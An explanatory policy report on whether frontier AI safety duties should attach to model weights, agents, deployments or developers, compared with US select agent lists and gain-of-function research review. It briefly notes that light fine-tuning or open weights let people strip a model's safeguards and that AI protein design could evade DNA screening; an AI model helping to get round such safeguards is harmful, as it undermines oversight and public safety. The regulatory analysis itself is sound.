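# Should frontier AI safety obligations attach to model weights, scaffolded agents, or deployments

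## What a frontier AI system consists of and how a legal duty attaches to it

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its day. Its models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few companies build it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The risks it lists include help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Most safety measures are still voluntary, and twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A few legislatures have begun to turn such practices into legal duties, such as assessing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft or reporting accidents.

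A frontier AI safety law must specify what triggers its duties. A law on medicines can simply attach them to the drug. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a drug usually cannot become riskier through anything its maker does after shipping it. Frontier AI can become riskier through its developer's later actions. What people call one "AI" consists of several parts, often held by different parties, and someone can change one part without changing the others.

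### From training run to deployment

To train a frontier model, the developer picks an architecture (the plan of calculations that turns an input into an output), gathers a very large body of text and other data, and uses thousands of chips to adjust the numbers in that plan until the outputs improve. Later rounds of training, called post-training, turn the raw model into a usable assistant and strengthen its reasoning. At this stage the developer controls the data, the computing power and the decision to stop.

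Training produces a file of numbers called the weights. Whoever holds the file can run, copy and alter it. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers and sells access over the internet remains the only holder, unless someone steals it. If the developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight, and the developer cannot recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model more easily than from a closed one, and can run it where nobody monitors them.

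Someone who holds a model's weights can modify the model without repeating the training run. One way is fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which someone trains a small set of extra numbers and attaches it to the unchanged original weights. Even light fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour enough to get round its safeguards.

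A weights file does nothing by itself. Other software, called the scaffold, has to feed it inputs and act on its outputs. The scaffold may include a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's request), a memory, a searchable database, tools such as a web browser, and a loop that returns each result to the model for another turn. Anyone who can use the model can build a scaffold, including a customer without access to the weights. The person running the model can often also choose how long it reasons before it answers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time.

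An agent is a model and a scaffold that together pursue a task over many steps. The agent's builder is often a different company from the model's developer, and can add a tool without changing the model, or replace the model and keep the tools. An agent may also contain many models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing power to train.

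The last step is deployment, in which somebody decides who may use the model or agent, for what, and with which safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, released a single underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that its safeguards pass certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. An inspector who looked only at the weights would see one model and miss that it has two deployments with quite different hazards. A deployment may also be internal, as when a developer uses a model to trade on financial markets and gives no outsider access to it.

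### Trigger, duty and duty-holder

The question of whether obligations should attach to weights, agents or deployments combines three decisions. Legislators have to choose a trigger, the condition that brings a duty into force. They have to specify what the duty requires someone to test, protect or disclose. And they have to name the duty-holder, who performs the duty and answers for failure.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats these decisions separately. Its duties are triggered when somebody trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They fall on the developer, which has more duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers' duties extend well beyond the model. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers internal governance, the security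 of unreleased weights and the company's own use of its models. The bill also protects employees who report dangers arising from the developer's "activities".

Conversely, a fact about a company can trigger a duty about its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a law that would apply to companies spending more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. One duty could be to keep an up-to-date public document on how each publicly available model should behave.

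The trigger for a legal duty can depend on more than the model or the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts triggers into four kinds: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of building the model; properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws; and impact, such as the number of commercial users.

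Choosing who should bear the duty is difficult because many parties build, modify and use an AI system. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers only two, the creator of a general-purpose model and the firm that adapts it to an application, and warns that rules enforced on individual application firms may miss the companies with the most influence over the technology. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes seven stages, from chip design to end use, and advises lawmakers to find the actor best placed to prevent the particular harm. That actor may well be a firm that modified another company's model. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), such a firm could be required to update documentation, test the modified model, add safeguards, and report incidents to the original developer or to an authority. The regulator would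 then have to watch a larger and more varied group of companies.

Five kinds of thing are candidates for the regulated unit:

- Weights: duties follow from the trained model, whatever anyone later builds around it.
- The agent: duties follow from the working assembly of models, tools, memory and instructions.
- The deployment: duties follow from making a model or agent available to certain people, for certain uses, under certain safeguards.
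- The activity: duties follow from doing a hazardous kind of work, such as using AI to design a pathogen, whichever model or agent does it.
- The developer: duties follow from being a certain kind of company, and cover its conduct as a whole.

Any of the five can trigger a duty, be what the duty covers, or both. The duty always falls on a person or a company, because a file cannot be held liable.

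### Two tests for a regulated unit

A unit tracks hazard well if a rule based on it is neither underinclusive, missing too many dangerous cases, nor overinclusive, covering too many harmless ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of each problem. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such information. The serious risk may come from using the two together, so a rule applied to each model separately would be underinclusive. Their overinclusive example is Texas' House Bill 1709, an unenacted 2025 bill about AI in consequential decisions. Its definitions were so broad that a small business might have owed an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media.

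Most laws use a measurable proxy for danger. Bullock and colleagues (2024) observe in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that training compute, the usual proxy for AI, is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Each step can introduce a mismatch between what the rule covers and the risk it is meant to address. A direct test of danger would avoid this mismatch, but the rule would be of little use if nobody could tell who fell under it.

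A unit is hard to evade if leaving its scope means giving up a lot of money or capability. US banks must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a large payment into several smaller ones. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on regulating frontier AI in 2023, took this as a warning about any threshold. A customer who splits a payment spends almost nothing and still moves the whole sum. But an AI developer that stays under a limit by building a weaker model gives up capability, so the law has arguably achieved its purpose.

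A company could also evade a duty without changing its technology, by dividing its research spending among subsidiaries so that none crosses a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to handle this, such as banking law's common-control tests, which treat companies under one owner as one. They add that so few firms work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They worry more about a trigger based on a dangerous property of the model itself, because a developer could stay out of scope, and save the cost of testing, by not looking for the property.

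Under Goodhart's law, which Bullock and colleagues cite, a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The two tests are therefore linked, because a unit that tracks hazard on the day a law passes will track it less well each year if avoidance is easy.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

A law that treats models and systems differently needs a boundary between them, but existing definitions draw it poorly. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which define a model only by its relation to a system.

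They trace much of the confusion to definitions that descend from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The textbook shaped the definitions that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, issued in 2019, and those shaped the international ISO standard, the US government's risk framework and the EU's AI Act. In the textbook, a model is a program's representation of the world, which helps it predict the effects of its actions, and something else decides how to act. The OECD kept the model separate from the decision-making in 2019, merged them in 2022, and by 2024 was describing a model in five ways within one document, including as a representation, a component and a rule for choosing actions. The OECD also stated that its definition of a system deliberately leaves liability aside, but lawmakers then used this vocabulary to decide who is liable.

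Sun and colleagues propose a narrower rule for today's neural networks. A model is the trained numbers plus the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models together with an interface to the outside world, the configuration and any other components. Applied part by part, the rule gives these results:

| Part | Model or system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model | Training sets them |
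| Exact architecture | Model | The weights produce nothing without it |
| LoRA add-on | Model | It consists of trained numbers and does not work alone |
| System prompt | System | It is text that the model receives |
| Look-up database | System | The model reads it while running |
| Temperature (how random the output is) | System | It is a setting that users can change after release |
| Safety filter | Depends | Some filters follow written rules, others contain trained numbers |
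| An agent's memory and planning modules | System | They surround the model and link its steps |

An agent is therefore always a system. The rule is workable, but the doubt about filters is awkward because such safeguards can be most of the difference between a public release and a restricted one.

Neither companies nor legislators consistently distinguish a model from a system. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" for GPT-4, while Google's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters in the finished product. Senate Bill No. 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "machine-based system", in words very close to the OECD's definition of an AI system. Read alone, that definition could cover a whole agent, but the statute elsewhere refers to combining a model with "other software", which suggests that the scaffold is not part of the model.

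The EU's AI Act places one set of duties on providers of general-purpose models and another on providers of high-risk systems, so the boundary between model and system affects which duties a company has. A company that modifies somebody else's product can also become a provider. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, a firm that rewrites a system prompt has not modified the model, but a firm that attaches a LoRA add-on has. They leave open how large a change must be before the result counts as a new model with its own duties.

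Courts and regulators have already faced this problem. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The defendants argued that the model could already write such text and that they had only exposed that ability. The court held them responsible based on what they had added, including altered system prompts and the configuration of safety constraints.

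Italy's data protection authority faced the reverse problem in 2023. It objected to ChatGPT partly because of the personal data OpenAI had used in training, but its order restricted the service. OpenAI restored access after adding disclosures and user rights, and never said publicly whether it had removed the data's influence from the weights. OpenAI controlled both the model and the service, but if one company had trained the model and another had run the chatbot, the order would have applied to a company that couldn't retrain the model.

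Sun and colleagues advise lawmakers who want to regulate more than a model's weights to do so in an express provision, without changing the technical meaning of "model". They concede that some boundaries remain unclear, including whether the external tools an agent calls are part of the system.

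## The select agent list: regulating named pathogens

For thirty years, US law has regulated the most dangerous microbes by naming them on a federal list. The list covers bacteria, viruses, fungi and toxins that could do severe harm, called select agents, and anyone who wants to hold one must register and accept controls. The main aim is biosecurity, which means preventing theft and deliberate misuse. Separate, older guidance covers biosafety, the prevention of laboratory accidents.

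### From a fraud case to a licensing system

In 1995 a US microbiologist bought three vials of the plague bacterium by mail after giving false reasons for wanting them. According to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), the buyer was an alleged white supremacist and the bacteria were inactivated. Prosecutors charged the buyer with mail fraud because possessing the vials was not a crime. A 1989 law punished people who held germs for use as weapons, but the government had to prove that the holder's purpose was not peaceful. That requirement fit the law closely to the danger but made it hard to use against someone who had not yet done anything.

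Congress responded with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. It required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents, register the facilities that transferred them and set safety rules for the transfers. HHS gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The rules applied only to transfers, so they didn't cover a laboratory that already had a stock and never transferred it.

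In October 2001 somebody sent anthrax bacteria through the US mail, and five people died. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year barred certain people from possessing select agents, including fugitives, users of illegal drugs and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended the existing controls on transfer to cover possession and use, and gave the Department of Agriculture a parallel list for threats to animals and plants. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) issued two rounds of interim rules, the second of which allowed more time for background checks, and then a final rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005).

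### How the controls work

Adding an agent to the list requires rulemaking. The 2002 Act requires HHS to consider the agent's effect on health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, whether treatments and vaccines exist, and anything else the Secretary thinks appropriate. The CDC breaks these into more specific factors, such as the fatality rate and the ease of production. A committee of government specialists advises the department, which publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and issues a final rule. No score puts an agent on the list automatically, and the National Research Council found in 2010 that officials had generally decided case by case.

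A university, company or government laboratory that wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must first register. It names the agents it will hold and the people who will have access, and writes a security plan for its site. The FBI checks each person. The laboratory must then restrict access, keep an inventory, record transfers and promptly report any theft, loss or release. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together, carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and inspectors may arrive unannounced. When they find violations, the programme can order corrections, suspend or revoke a registration, or refer the case for civil penalties or for criminal penalties of up to ten years in prison.

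The duties vary by agent. Since 2012, Tier 1 agents have carried extra security requirements because they combine the greatest risk of deliberate misuse with the potential for mass casualties or similar devastation. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* allows exclusions for weakened strains and inactive toxins. Diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample are exempt if they secure, report and destroy it.

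HHS and the Department of Agriculture must review the list at least every two years. It now has 63 entries, down from 82 in 2010, and 230 institutions had registered in 2024. The latest revision took effect on 16 January 2025 and removed five agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and rarely pass from person to person. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) shows how slow revision can be. The removal took almost five years from the CDC's first request for views in March 2020, even though 325 of the 335 comments favoured removing at least one *Brucella* species.

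### What a list does well

With a list, people can know in advance whether the law applies to them. A laboratory manager can look up a name before ordering a sample, and an inspector can check the freezer against the register. A list also makes it possible to enforce rules on possession itself. After 2002, prosecutors no longer needed to show what a person intended to do with an unregistered stock, which had been the difficulty with the 1989 law.

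The third advantage is a chain of custody. When one registered laboratory transfers a culture to another, the culture keeps its name and legal status. In *Committee Findings and Conclusions*, the closing chapter of the National Academies' 2010 study, the committee called a list of names "a reasonable model" for this purpose. It expected the rules to make weapons harder, but not impossible, to acquire, since many select agents also occur in nature.

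The programme reports no confirmed theft from a registered institution since 2003, and no reported illness among the general public from work in regulated laboratories. That is a good record, but the regulator compiled it, and nobody knows how many thefts would have occurred without the rules.

Pathogens are harder to keep track of than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. Microbes reproduce, so someone could take a little of a culture and leave the number of vials unchanged, much as a thief can copy a weights file and leave the original in place. A 2009 National Research Council report advised the government to stop requiring laboratories to count vials, because the counts gave a false sense of security. It recommended keeping records of what each laboratory held, where it was stored, and who had access to it.

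### The cost to legitimate research

The same controls apply to scientists who work on vaccines and treatments. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an official estimate that the CDC's draft rules, posted in December 2002, would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 the following year.

A 2010 study by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, quoted by the National Research Council, found that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive per paper, measured by grant money. Casadevall and Relman found about ten times as many papers on anthrax toxin as on the bacterium's outer capsule. They thought the most likely reason was that capsule research has to take place under the select agent rules. The capsule has yielded effective vaccine components, so the rules may have slowed work on defences against anthrax, the agent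 that prompted them. The Council nevertheless described the overall size of the rules' effect on research as unknown.

Defenders of the programme accept that it has drawbacks. When APHIS announced the 2025 removals, it said that the rules keep the public safe but also limit research into countermeasures. The National Research Council reported that researchers agreed that the government should regulate select agents. The argument for controlling access is that a single stolen culture could kill many people, while the controls make research slower and more expensive. This argument is persuasive for agents that spread easily and have no good treatment. It was weak for *Brucella*, because infections are treatable and rarely fatal, and commenters said that the rules were discouraging people from entering the field.

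Officials have sometimes kept an agent off the list for the sake of research. In early 2004 they left out the SARS virus, partly to avoid hampering the scientists studying it, but they added it later.

### Where names stop working

The boundaries between pathogens aren't as sharp as their names suggest. Many species have both harmless and dangerous strains, and a tiny genetic change can make a microbe harmless while larger ones make no difference. The National Research Council gave the example of a SARS researcher with scores of related viruses, none quite identical to the original. If the law lists "SARS virus", it is unclear whether the researcher must register all of them. Registering viruses the law doesn't cover wastes time and money, and failing to register one it does cover is a crime.

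Congress tried to draw a more exact line for smallpox by making it a crime to possess material sharing 85 per cent of the virus's gene sequence. The statute left unclear whether that meant a fragment covering 85 per cent of the genome or a whole genome that was 85 per cent identical. On the second reading, the law could have covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. The government's biosecurity advisory board called for repeal in 2006. Two years later the Justice Department announced that the statute applied only to viruses that cause smallpox, which left open how to tell from a sequence whether a virus does.

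Regulations can draw distinctions that available tests cannot detect. In 2012 HHS excluded the less dangerous of the two main variants of monkeypox virus from the select agent list. During the 2022 outbreak the available diagnostic tests could not distinguish between them, so any sample of unknown variant counted as a select agent. The CDC later proposed to list only the dangerous variant by name, then dropped the proposal in the 2024 rule, partly because of this testing problem.

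Engineered hybrids are even harder to regulate by name. In November 2021 HHS added hybrids of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes Covid-19 to the list. The entry covers viruses that result from a particular kind of deliberate manipulation, so it describes what a researcher does as much as it describes a pathogen. In that respect it resembles the separate federal policies on risky experiments.

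The list also does not cover agents that nobody has yet assessed, because scientists must discover, name and study an agent before HHS can consider adding it. One commenter on the latest revision argued that a list could no longer deal with unknown and engineered threats, and asked for a tiered programme based on risk. The CDC replied in the Federal Register that its statute requires it to keep a list, although it might consider more tiers. Because Congress had fixed the regulated unit, the agency could only make adjustments within it.

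DNA synthesis weakens the chain of custody, because somebody who can build a virus doesn't need to get a sample from a registered sender. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) dates the concern to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus chemically. The select agent rules cover the complete synthetic genome of a listed virus. But a DNA company receives only a sequence, and has to decide whether one that is 98 or 90 per cent identical to a listed virus's sequence still counts as that virus. Two pieces of a genome can also each fall outside the rules even though the rules cover the genome they form when joined.

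### The 2010 attempt to replace names with predictions

The advisory board that wanted the smallpox statute repealed also suggested a more ambitious reform. If scientists could predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would be dangerous, the law could cover any organism predicted to be dangerous and would not need a list. The National Institutes of Health asked the National Research Council what this would require.

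The National Academies committee concluded that an organism's select agent status could not be predicted from its genome, for two reasons. First, the status depends partly on facts that are not in the genome, such as economic impact, public fear and the availability of treatments. Second, biological prediction gets harder as it moves from a single protein to a group of proteins acting together, then to a whole organism, and finally to an organism interacting with others. Predicting whether a microbe causes disease and spreads falls in the hardest category because the outcome also depends on the host. The committee thought that a statute with prison sentences needs more certainty than such predictions could offer, and that only actual experience with an agent was a reliable guide to its hazard. A method that could predict danger would also have let people design dangerous organisms.

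The committee proposed classification instead. To classify a sequence is only to decide whether it resembles a known select agent closely enough to share its name and legal status. The National Research Council compared the idea with three ways in which someone might make a dangerous agent:

| Method | Feasibility in 2010 | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Modify a listed agent | Feasible | Compare the whole genome with listed agents |
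| Combine parts of known organisms | Possible, but not for a radically new agent | Compare the genome part by part |
| Design entirely new genes | Improbable | Prediction, which did not exist |

Classification would have kept the list and made it clearer what the list covered. Maintaining the classification would have required 82 lists of genetic parts, several thousand profiles for recognising them and a small permanent staff.

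A clear line also lets an evader see where the rules end. The committee replied that the rules were only meant to impede access to known agents, and that the line could include the most plausible modifications. For sequences just outside it, the committee outlined a "yellow flag" system. A central database would flag sequences of concern, with the evidence for each, and scientists would review the flags and remove any that proved unfounded. A flag would prompt a DNA company to contact the customer but would not make anything illegal. A central record of flagged orders could also reveal someone who had divided a genome between two suppliers. The committee offered both systems for consideration but did not recommend them.

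### Screening DNA orders, and what AI has changed

Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s. In 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life-science funding to use suppliers that screen orders, and in November 2026 it replaced that framework with a stricter one. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, who must check their customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. NIST, a federal standards agency, will test the screening software and maintain the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must block jobs that an approved screener has not authorised. Offenders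 can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy makes much of the yellow flag idea mandatory and moves the check from the stored pathogen to the order. But it applies only where federal money is involved. A privately funded laboratory may buy from anyone, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills before Congress could close this gap. One, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Commerce Department write binding rules, and several DNA manufacturers support it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have backed mandatory screening in general by signing FAI's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

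AI protein design has weakened an important assumption behind the 2010 judgement. The committee knew of only a few proteins designed to fold in a new way, and it assumed that synthetic pathogens would consist largely or entirely of genes from existing ones. Classification by resemblance depends on that assumption. AI tools can now generate working protein sequences, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* warns that motivated people could use such tools to get past screening. Screening for similarity to known sequences may miss a new sequence that has the same function, so regulators again need to predict function, at least for single proteins. The committee's doubts were about predicting disease from a whole genome, a much harder problem that success with proteins does not solve.

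Google DeepMind has built a trial system, SynthID Bio, that watermarks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function, so that a DNA company could recognise a design's origin. It helps only with designs from tools that apply the watermark. NTI also wants Congress to let NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

Other gaps are unrelated to AI. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, relays several US specialists' views on the new policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but feared that a buyer could still split an order among suppliers, as bank customers split payments to stay under a reporting limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy does not cover. She also noted that researchers can alter an organism's DNA in many ways without ordering any from a supplier,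 and screeners never see that work.

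## Reviewing experiments instead of listing pathogens

A laboratory can lawfully hold a listed pathogen and then make it more dangerous. The select agent rules control who has the pathogen and how they store it, but they require advance approval for only a few kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen resistant to drugs. Other experiments could turn an unlisted microbe into a threat. US officials have therefore spent two decades developing a second set of rules that cover research based on what it does or may produce.

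### Seven experiments of concern

In 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had added a mouse immune gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. They hoped the altered virus would make mice infertile, but it killed even many vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but somebody might try the same method on smallpox.

A National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink considered such cases in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It proposed that experts should review seven kinds of experiment before anyone carried them out. These were experiments that would:

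- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, meaning more harmful to its host, or make a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species a pathogen infects;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help somebody turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

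The list of experiments includes no pathogen names. Many of the experiments serve medicine, so the committee did not want to ban them. Scientists study drug resistance, for instance, to find drugs that overcome it. The committee wanted the biosafety committees that universities already ran for genetic engineering to review such work first, and a national board to advise on the whole system. The government created the board in 2004, but for years did not require these reviews.

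### The bird flu experiments of 2011

In late 2011, the public learned that two groups, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch and pass on influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters said the work showed which mutations to watch for in wild birds. Opponents feared that the virus would escape or that someone would use the published method to recreate it.

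The advisory board first urged the journals to leave out the methods. In March 2012 it approved revised versions of both papers, although a third of the voting members opposed publishing the Rotterdam one. Both appeared in full that year. Influenza researchers meanwhile stopped such experiments voluntarily, for about a year according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

H5N1 was already a select agent, so a longer list would not have helped. The viruses also already existed by the time the board argued about them. If someone had reviewed the proposals before the government funded the work, as the Fink report recommended, the same argument would have taken place while the researchers could still change the experiments.

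### From fifteen pathogens to pandemic potential

The government issued its first compulsory policy in March 2012. It covered "dual use research of concern", which is legitimate research whose results somebody could directly misuse to cause widespread harm. A project fell under the policy only if it involved one of 15 listed agents, could be expected to produce one of seven effects, and met that general definition. The seven effects largely followed the Fink report, but officials left out weaponisation and added two others: making a population more susceptible to a pathogen and recreating an extinct pathogen.

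More rules followed in February 2013, a month after the H5N1 researchers ended their pause in research (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). In *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, Malakoff and Enserink (2013) called the rules a direct response to the controversy and noted that some advocates of tougher controls were still unhappy. A companion policy in 2014 required universities and other institutions to set up their own reviews.

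The list of 15 kept the paperwork down, because most biologists could see at once that their work fell outside it. But it omitted the SARS virus, so the policy covered a plan to make H5N1 more contagious but not the same plan for SARS.

In October 2014 the White House tried to deal with this another way, but officials again started from the names of viruses. According to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014), the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists to suspend current ones. Gain-of-function experiments alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more harmful or more contagious.

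The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS issued a framework for deciding whether to fund such experiments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described this as closing a chapter after six years of debate. The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" rather than to a list of named pathogens. A pathogen qualified only if it was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if someone had increased its virulence or its ability to spread. A departmental panel reviewed proposals that met these criteria.

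This review was much closer to the hazard than a list of names, but it covered only highly virulent pathogens, and funding officials referred only a handful of projects to the panel. Covid-19 exposed the problem with requiring high virulence, because the disease has a low fatality rate but is so contagious that it still caused worldwide devastation (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). In 2022 the advisory board drafted a proposal to extend reviews beyond pathogens with high fatality rates.

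### The Boston University dispute

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a study of a hybrid Covid virus. They wanted to know whether the Omicron variant's spike, the protein with which the virus enters cells, explained why Omicron caused milder disease. They put that spike on the original 2020 strain and tested the hybrid in a type of mouse that is unusually vulnerable to Covid. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of the mice infected with it, compared with none for Omicron and all for the original strain.

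Critics accused the university of making a more dangerous virus, while the university said it had made a less dangerous one. Each was right by its own comparison, because the hybrid was deadlier than Omicron but less deadly than the original virus. The 2017 framework depended on whether someone had "enhanced" a pathogen, but it gave no rule for choosing which parent to compare a hybrid with.

The other disagreement was over whether the study had federal funding. The paper listed grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and an NIH official said that the scientists should have told the agency about their plans. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, the university said that the rules didn't apply because the study had no federal funding, and that the grants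 had only helped to develop tools that the team later used.

The select agent list did not settle the matter either, because its entry for SARS-Covid hybrids does not cover a cross between two variants of the Covid virus. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had both reviewed and approved the work, but not under the federal framework that critics thought should apply.

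### The short life of the 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House merged the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017 into one and widened all of them. The University of Utah's procedures for following the policy describe two categories of research. Category 1 research was overseen by the institution and the funding agency. The earlier list of 15 agents grew to include every select agent and most other pathogens that need high-security laboratories, and the list of effects grew from seven to nine. Category 2 covered work that might create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential, and added a review by the federal department.

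Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the policy would give the closest scrutiny to research on extinct pathogens and new weight to dangers to crops and livestock. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave it an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the older guidance, but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. An opinion article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health praised the policy as the clearest set of rules in the world for such science. The article still called for Congress to extend it to research without federal money, and for rules on computational tools such as AI.

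NIH (2025) planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May the president signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to replace the policy and, in the meantime, to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The replacement was due in 2025 but came out on 20 July 2026.

### What the July 2026 policy covers

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. It covers any biological agent, including newly discovered ones, and defines an agent as any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin, natural or engineered, that can harm people, animals, plants, food or the environment.

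An experiment matters under the policy if it may lead to one of seven outcomes:

1. The agent causes more harm. This includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.
2. The agent escapes immunity, or a vaccine against it stops working.
3. The agent resists useful drugs or other treatments, or becomes harder to detect.
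4. The agent survives longer, passes more easily between hosts or is easier to disperse.
5. The agent infects new species or new kinds of tissue.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. An extinct or eradicated agent exists again.

These are essentially the seven effects of 2012 without the list of 15 agents. To separate worrying experiments from routine ones, the policy also requires that the research be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The definition covers events that do substantial damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals and impairs the health system, or a trade restriction on an important farm product. The policy sets no minimum death rate, so a contagious virus that rarely kills could qualify, which it could not under the 2017 framework.

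How likely a listed outcome is then decides what happens to the research:

| Likelihood of a listed outcome | Result, if serious consequences for society could follow |
|---|---|
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | No special review |
| Non-trivial, in the judgement of relevant experts | "Potential" dangerous research, eligible for funding after review |
| Substantial, or the outcome is the aim or actual result of the work | Dangerous research, for which federal funding is prohibited |

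The line between the last two rows is the most important in the policy, because it separates a delay from a ban. But the policy does not define a "substantial" risk. Under a footnote to the prohibition, readers must also weigh the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments against the harm to society. It is hard to see how someone applying a flat ban could do that, unless they do it earlier, when deciding whether the research is dangerous.

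A separate part of the policy prohibits funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern outside the United States. The agency can fund other research abroad only after assessing the threat and the quality of local oversight.

### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a university virologist has found a new bat virus and wants NIH money to grow it in human airway cells, to see how the cells respond. The virus is not on any pathogen list. The virologist does not want to adapt it to humans, but viruses mutate, and mutants that grow better in human cells will take over the culture. The work might therefore change which species the virus infects.

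Before applying, the virologist has to decide whether the proposal meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. An honest virologist would say this research is potentially dangerous. The virologist and the university's review entity, a group of at least five qualified people without conflicts of interest, write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. Another university official certifies that the application is accurate.

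NIH then checks the attestation and may disagree with it. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, it requests a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that it does not produce a dangerous result. Extra locks or better air filters alone are not enough. The virologist might, for example, replace the live virus with harmless particles that carry only its surface protein. That would answer some questions about how the virus enters cells, but not about how it grows in them.

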